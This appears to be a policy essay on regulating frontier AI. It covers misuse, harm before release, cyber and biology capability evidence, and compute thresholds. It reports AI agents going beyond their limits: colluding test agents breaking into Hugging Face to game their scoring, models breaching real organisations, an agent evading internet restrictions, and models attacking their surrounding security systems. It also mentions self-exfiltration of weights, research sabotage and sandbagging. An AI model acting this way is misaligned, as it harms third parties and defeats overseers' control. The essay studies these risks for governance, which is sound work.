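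Phishing is Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example. A criminal asks a model for an email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and includes a link. The text is harmless, and the model has no access to the malicious page behind the link. To refuse every phishing email, it would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same problem applies to biological weapons, since most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary biology. They want the main defences, such as email filters, to be placed where attacks arrive. They also want regulators to ask how much risk a model adds to what people could already do.

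Anderljung and colleagues had accepted much of this in 2023. They wrote that the harm may depend almost entirely on a context the developer can't see, and that a capability should count as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk compared with a world without the model. They also recommended a defence outside the model, which is for companies that make DNA to screen their orders. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that it is a mistake to rule out either kind.

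Testers can assess a model's capabilities without knowing who will use it. For example, whether it can break into a well-defended network without human help depends on the model and the tools it has. Regulators need this information to judge whether releasing the model is safe, which also depends on who gets access and how quickly defenders can repair their systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor want that information too. They recommend red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to give early warning of what real attackers will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead it, because a developer has little reason to look for an attack it can't prevent. Their recommendation is close to the testing and visibility that Anderljung and colleagues propose.

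The disagreement is mostly about what should happen after a worrying result. Narayanan and Kapoor would use it to prepare defences elsewhere, while Anderljung and colleagues would also restrict the model or withhold it. Restriction makes sense when a capability is rare and defenders need time. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for limiting access to Mythos in 2026. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly released models added little risk in finding security flaws. Their method of comparing risks is still sound, but their conclusion was about much weaker models.

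Their objection narrows the case for frontier rules. Withholding a model because it writes persuasive emails would make little sense, since any useful model can write them and email filters are a better defence.

### Does the word "frontier" draw attention from present harms?

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. An opinion piece published that month by AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, said that the policy debate had taken a wrong turn and increasingly resembled "safety washing". The piece attacked the whole agenda on "frontier models". The word "frontier" can itself add to the problem by drawing attention to what the next model might do and away from harm that has already happened, such as someone losing benefits because of a faulty risk score. Companies that sell AI may also prefer a debate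 about future models to stricter rules for their current products, and several of them employed people who co-wrote the 2023 paper.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing AI, and that frontier rules should be only one part of a wider policy. But lawmakers have limited time, so work on frontier rules could still delay action on existing risks.

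Later events give the critics some support. California and New York both enacted frontier laws in late 2025. In 2026, Colorado repealed its law on high-risk AI and the EU postponed its high-risk duties. But the repeal and the postponement had other causes, mainly worries about cost in Colorado and late standards in the EU. A frontier law may be easier to pass because it applies to a handful of very large developers rather than to every employer with a screening tool.

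Governments can use the term "frontier" and still put present harms first, since their priorities depend more on their own choices than on the term. The World Internet Conference's report says the most pressing concerns are crime and other misuse, unreliable information, and failures in critical systems, all of which already cause real harm. It says the conditions that could lead to a catastrophe are not well enough understood, but still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

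### Harm before release

The 2023 paper says briefly that models can do harm before their release, as a reason for licensing development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develops the point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It compares tests before release with crash tests for cars. Crash tests work because the main danger is to people who buy and use the car, whereas a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

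METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Someone could steal it. An employee could misuse it while nobody outside the company knows it exists. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers, and this might start during training. A test just before release would come too late in each case. Theft is also hard to rule out once a model exists, because a company can end misuse of a public service by switching it off, but the weights are still worth stealing.

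The versions that employees use may be more dangerous than the public ones. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), developers often do research with "helpful-only" models, which try to comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a "very active role" in designing its successor. If so, a fault in an internal model could affect later models that the public uses.

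*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers will always use their most advanced systems internally first, and that competition may lead them to release less. Rules that apply only after release would then miss some of the most capable models.

A law that applies only when a company sells or deploys a model also leaves regulators poorly informed. Customers, researchers and journalists soon notice problems with a public product, but they can't see an internal one. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator can demand details of a model only if it already knows the model exists. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, would let the government request code and weights from developers, but its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

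Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers most internal use, though nobody has tested this reading. Even if it does, the EU's Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model only when the provider places it on the market. The laws in California and New York explicitly mention internal use and require large developers to send regulators confidential summaries of its risks every three months. These summaries are hard to check without the test results, and an internal model can change a great deal in three months. Engineers may fine-tune it every day and connect it to new tools, even if no single change seems important enough to report.

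The case for regulating internal use is more speculative when it depends on models acting against their developers' wishes. Theft and misuse by employees are more ordinary risks that are enough to justify strong security and some reporting. METR also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle.

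Regulation that starts this early would slow safety research along with other development if it treated every experiment as deployment, because researchers have to run unfinished models to find their faults. A duty that begins with widespread use would exempt small experiments, but companies would need to know when use becomes widespread. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

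## How strong is the evidence that frontier models are dangerous?

When Anderljung and colleagues argued for frontier rules in 2023, they thought no existing model had dangerous capabilities. Three years later, there is a good deal of evidence, but it is uneven. British government testers have watched models take over realistic computer networks. In biology, the largest published trial found that language models made little difference to novices. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into the systems of real organisations.

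Much of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, in which testers give a model a task and measure how well it does. A good score shows what the model can do under test conditions, but not whether a criminal could get as much out of the public version or get past the people who defend a real network.

### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It runs some tests on cyber ranges, which are imitation networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from the first look around to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

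In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in later tests a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer Mythos was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

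Ten attempts per version are too few to conclude much from the difference between 3 and 6 successes. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

The Last Ones was also an easy target. Mythos Preview began with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to obtain. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but could not say how it would do against good defences.

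AISI also tracks how fast such skills improve. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of smaller hacking tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

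The estimates are least reliable for the best models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't measure how much further its ability goes. For most tasks, AISI relied on experts' guesses about how long the work would take. It also capped how much text a model could process on each task to keep the results comparable over time, which makes newer models look weaker than they are.

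### A network with no planted weakness

Zero Energy is a harder range than The Last Ones and, unlike it, has no route to success designed into the network. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for corporate, management and research work, protected internal traffic and automated security software. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI tells the model only to gain administrator control of the research network. AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

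On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, because a model with a 78% success rate would achieve that only about once in twenty tries.

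The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

However, a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. AISI had also turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services.

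Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own.

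### OpenAI's Critical designation

Developers also test their own models. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level.

A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

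- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

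OpenAI chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results, so outsiders have to take much of its assessment on trust. One reason to believe the designation is that it delayed and restricted a product the company wanted to sell. But describing a model as exceptionally capable also helps to advertise it.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an outside check by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI. Irregular asked both models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

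| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These scores confirm that Astra was a large improvement. They are weaker evidence that it can break into *many* well-protected systems, because it failed most of the Hard challenges and all of the Elite ones. But the difficulty levels are a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Astra could also qualify as Critical through the second condition, and on CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

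### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

For its tests, AISI switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions of the models. OpenAI responded that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections than the version AISI tested, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* from TRT Haber. The tests therefore overstate what the model will do for a criminal with an ordinary account. In OpenAI's trials of ways to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, although software that screens conversations and monitors accounts may catch some of these.

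The result without safeguards applies to a thief who has the model's weights, and to an employee using an internal version that never had safeguards. A regulator needs to know what a company's models can do without safeguards to decide how well the company should guard them.

A more serious weakness is that no human defenders were watching The Last Ones or Zero Energy. An attack that takes 15 hours gives a good security team plenty of time to notice, and AISI's tests can't show how often a model would be quick or quiet enough to succeed against one.

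Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though many criminals would probably use them that way.

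Researchers have not agreed on a method for turning scores like these into an estimate of risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. The cyber tests are still good evidence that the capability exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how often anyone will use it successfully.

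### A laboratory trial with novices

Language models do well on written tests of biology, but this doesn't show that they help anyone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest randomised trial so far of whether they do (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access only to the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

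The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in research and received safety training but no technical instruction. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus.

Four people with language models completed this sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and as a group they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

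Participants often struggled to get useful help from the models, which frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. Of the participants with access to the models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

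The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to finish. Because so few did, the results are compatible with language models multiplying the success rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range included no benefit.

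The design was otherwise careful. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. One of the two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI developers, but the funders had no authority over the design. The trial's main limitation as evidence about weapons is that the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and make the whole process work.

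### Why a developer may still be worried

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*).

This is compatible with the trial, because most of the participants were undergraduates. A well-resourced group could employ trained scientists, who know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why language models have done better in studies with experts. Scientists also have the manual skills that the novices lacked, so good advice may help them more.

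The trial also used older models. It ended in August 2025, ten months before Anthropic's judgement, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so nobody knows how much the newer models would help a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A small average effect can also matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose a model raised an attacker's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 1.4%, the same proportional increase as in the pooled analysis. Researchers would need more than 11,000 people in each group to detect that increase reliably, yet it would seriously raise the risk of a pandemic.

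A developer's judgement about its own model is weaker evidence than a trial with trained scientists would be. The evidence on biology justifies testing models and restricting some of their answers, but it doesn't show that current models have made biological weapons easy to produce.

### Models that attacked real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

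Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. AISI had also given agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs they acted against real people in ways that were not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

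The stage at which an incident happens determines which rules could have prevented it.

| Incident | Stage | Kind of rule that could have applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Testing | A duty on developers to contain models under test |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Testing | A duty on developers to contain models under test |
| AISI's agents act against real people | Testing | A duty on anyone who tests dangerous models, including governments |
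| OpenAI's agent contacts an outside chatbot | Training | A duty on developers to secure training runs |

A law that applied only from a model's release would not have covered any of the four cases. Nor would a rule on sensitive uses, since nobody was using the models for hiring, medicine or any other listed purpose. Frontier laws in general fit AISI's case poorly, because they place duties on developers and AISI doesn't develop the models it tests.

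These incidents partly answer the complaint that the cyber evidence comes from simulations. The victims were real, and no tester had weakened their systems in advance. But the incidents are a poor guide to what a criminal could do, because few criminals could run hundreds of agents at once. And OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

They do make it less speculative that a model could cause unintended harm before release. After the break-in, OpenAI built a simulated test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The Next Web reported in September that AISI got the opposite ranking in a different simulation. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of Astra carried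 out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's good behaviour in one such test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

### Attacks by people using AI

The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department suffered AI-assisted cyberattacks in late 2026, according to The Jakarta Post. The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Millions of claimants could not use many of its online services for days, TRT Haber reports, and by early December the British government had not said who was responsible.

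These attacks involved models in real use, but they are hard to count as evidence about frontier models. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model found the weakness and carried out the attack, or that it wrote a few emails. The attackers might have used a public chat service, a stolen model or an old one that anybody can download, and different rules would apply in each case. They might also have succeeded without AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale, but unlikely to change what they want.

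The public record of incidents is probably incomplete. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Companies that discover an incident during a private test may have little reason to announce it. OpenAI learned the source of the July attack only after the victim had made it public.

### How far behind are open models?

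Restricting a closed model protects people only until someone releases an equally capable model with open weights. The time between the two releases therefore measures how long a restriction can work.

Citing AISI's reporting, Haigh estimates this lag at four to six months and expects open models to match Astra's cyber capability during 2027, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an open equivalent would arrive between January and March 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, and its open equivalent would arrive between March and May.

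If open models lag the best closed models by four to six months, and the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, open models are about one doubling behind. They could therefore complete tasks roughly half as long. This estimate is rough because the lag may differ between kinds of task and can change. A single strong open release can shorten the lag suddenly, and it would lengthen if a company stopped publishing the weights of its best models.

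By the same estimate, an open model should have matched the April version of Mythos Preview by about October 2026. An open model's score on The Last Ones would be the most direct check. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos gave defenders about half a year before attackers could use something similar without restrictions. That is long enough to fix many known flaws, but probably too short to replace the old systems that Haigh warns organisations can no longer scan, update or monitor.

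## How can a law tell which models and developers are at the frontier?

Most frontier laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, because a developer can calculate this before training begins. Test results come too late to determine which developers have to test their models. For example, AISI spent five months on the simulated network that GPT-6 Astra later took over.

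### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number performed per second. Laws usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one A100 does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a developer would need about 53,000 of them to reach 10²⁵ operations (1 followed by 25 zeros) in that time.

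For a language model, engineers can estimate the total from two numbers they choose in advance. One is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. The standard estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

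Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is 3.6 times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, but only about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws. The company would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the state threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

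### The EU's thresholds

The EU has a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all, set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says this amount of computation is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training set. By the formula, such a model would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

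The Commission had first proposed 10²², according to the law firm Bird & Bird's commentary, *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The higher threshold is still only an indicator. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute its training used, and a smaller model can qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The 400-billion-parameter model used 360 times the threshold, so there is little doubt that it qualifies.

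The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that bring systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or of learning that the model will reach it, which may be before training ends. The provider can argue in the notification that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end if the Commission agrees with the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

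Many firms modify models that other companies trained. Under the guidelines, such a firm becomes a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a software firm fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of hospital notes, it would use 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and would then have to document only its own changes.

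The original provider may keep its training compute secret. The law firm Freshfields explains that a firm that can't estimate the figure should use a third of 10²⁵ as its threshold if the model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Oddly, a firm that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the example model would therefore become a provider if it didn't know the original figure, but not if it did. The original developer never has to apply the one-third test to its own model, because its later work belongs to the same model's life cycle, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

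The one-third rule exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main training run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. But a modification far below the one-third threshold can still be dangerous. For example, a firm could train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, which the EU's Court of Justice could interpret differently.

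### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that training compute works better than any other measure as an initial filter. They rely on scaling laws, the finding that a model's error at predicting text falls fairly regularly as training compute rises. A lower error usually comes with better performance on other tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it.

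Other measures, such as tests of a model's abilities, may track the danger more closely, but they can't be used until the model exists. Compute can be estimated before training starts, because a large training run can need tens of thousands of chips and companies plan it carefully. A law can use that estimate to require good security during training, when a thief could already steal the weights.

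Training a model with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. At those prices, the example model would cost about $25 million. These figures cover only the chips for the main training run, not staff or experiments, but they are high enough that a compute threshold would leave out most universities and small start-ups without a special exemption for them.

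That protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would cost as much in around 2031 as 10²⁵ did in 2024.

Outsiders can also check compute fairly easily. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how long a customer ran them without needing to see the customer's data or the model's design. To avoid the rules, a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping its other abilities, but if it cut compute and kept the same methods, it would usually get a worse model.

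### The case against compute

The computer scientist Sara Hooker challenged compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, who reply to her, she questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to improve its capabilities, and better capabilities tend to increase risk, but none of these relationships is exact. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Risk also depends on how many people want to attack and how well their targets can defend themselves, which training compute can't measure.

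Developers can also improve a model without more compute, for example by using better data or new designs (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Specialised biological models are a particular problem for compute thresholds because they generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of their data. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold made sense, because there was little research on scaling laws for these models and many more organisations could afford to build one.

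Their main reply to Hooker is that she overlooks what a threshold is for. They want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine, and then use the results to decide which safeguards each model needs. This is a good answer for a large model that turns out to be harmless, since its developer only has to notify the authorities and run some tests, but it doesn't help with a small, dangerous model that nobody would be required to test.

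### Better models with the same training compute

Distillation is one way to make a small model more capable. A developer has a large "teacher" model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trains a smaller "student" model on this text. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that, for small models, distillation is cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems itself and is rewarded when it succeeds.

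Suppose the student has 8 billion parameters and first trains on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The 400-billion-parameter model then generates 10 billion tokens of worked solutions. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, adding 8 × 10²¹ operations. Training the student on the solutions adds another 4.8 × 10²⁰. The AI Act's preamble says that the total should include compute spent on generating training data, but here that adds only about 1%. The student remains well below 10²⁵ operations unless the regulator also counts the compute used to train the teacher.

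The threshold is still useful despite distillation, because somebody has to train the teacher first, and the threshold can catch that model. The student also may not match the teacher, as the cheap attempts to recreate ChatGPT in 2023 showed. But the student's developer may be a different company in a different country, and its model may have no safeguards.

Heim and Koessler cited estimates that fine-tuning and similar methods, applied after the main training run, can also improve a model as much as multiplying its original compute by 5 to 20. For the example model, the low end would be equivalent to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, above the American threshold. Heim and Koessler still recommended counting only the main run, because later training used little compute and developers repeated it often. They expected these methods to help large models at least as much as small ones, so small models would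 rarely overtake much larger ones.

That advice is now outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to the main training run, and calls it "perilous" to base a rule on one particular use of computing power. The EU's choice to count all training before release now looks better, but it still misses improvements that come from how people use the finished model.

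A model can often solve harder problems if it writes a long chain of reasoning or tries several answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that, on hard reasoning tasks, a developer can roughly substitute this computation at the time of use for training compute. The example model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations and a 100,000-token answer takes 100 times as many. The training compute is 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in both cases.

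*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that all of them count computation during training and none imposes a duty based on computation during use. A threshold for use would be awkward because the amount of computation varies with the customer and the question. Testers could instead measure what a model does when allowed to compute for a long time, but a law would still need a way to choose which models to test.

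### How many models are above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give the research organisation Epoch AI's estimates for April 2025 and their own forecasts. They gave each range in brackets a 90% probability of containing the true number.

| Threshold | April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
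| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

To make the forecasts, Kumar and Manning assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, and divided this between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020 to 2023, the true numbers all fell within their ranges. They had used data from those same years to build the method, so this is weaker support than it seems.

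These forecasts could be higher or lower than the number of models a law would cover. Some of the models will never be available in Europe or the United States, and some that generate only images or video may not be general-purpose. But the forecasts leave out versions that other companies modify. One developer can release several models, so the number of companies a regulator has to deal with should be much smaller than the number of models.

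As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a fixed threshold already covers more models each year, and a lower one would cover still more, including those of smaller companies. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology changes and lets it move the threshold up or down. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the proposed federal FRONTIER Act uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ and would let a Commerce Department official raise the Act's thresholds, but it mentions no power to lower them. Raising the compute threshold would save work because fewer models would be covered, but it wouldn't help if smaller models became dangerous.

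### Other ways to identify the frontier

Each of the main alternatives can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it may wrongly include | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | A large model with no dangerous capabilities | A distilled or biological model |
| Tested capabilities | During or after training | A model that saw the test answers in training | An ability that testers failed to elicit |
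| Distance from the best model | After comparing it with rivals | A strong model with no dangerous capabilities | An older model that is still dangerous |
| Number of users | After release | A popular homework helper | A model with restricted access |
| Company's revenue or spending | When it does its accounts | A rich company with harmless models | A new company with few sales |

### Tested capabilities

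A law could apply to any model that passes a certain test, such as breaking into a simulated network. Such a test measures danger more directly than compute does, but failing it is weak evidence that a model is safe. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answer, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. A company could also choose easy tests or train the model to do badly on them. Some researchers worry that a model might deliberately underperform, which they call sandbagging.

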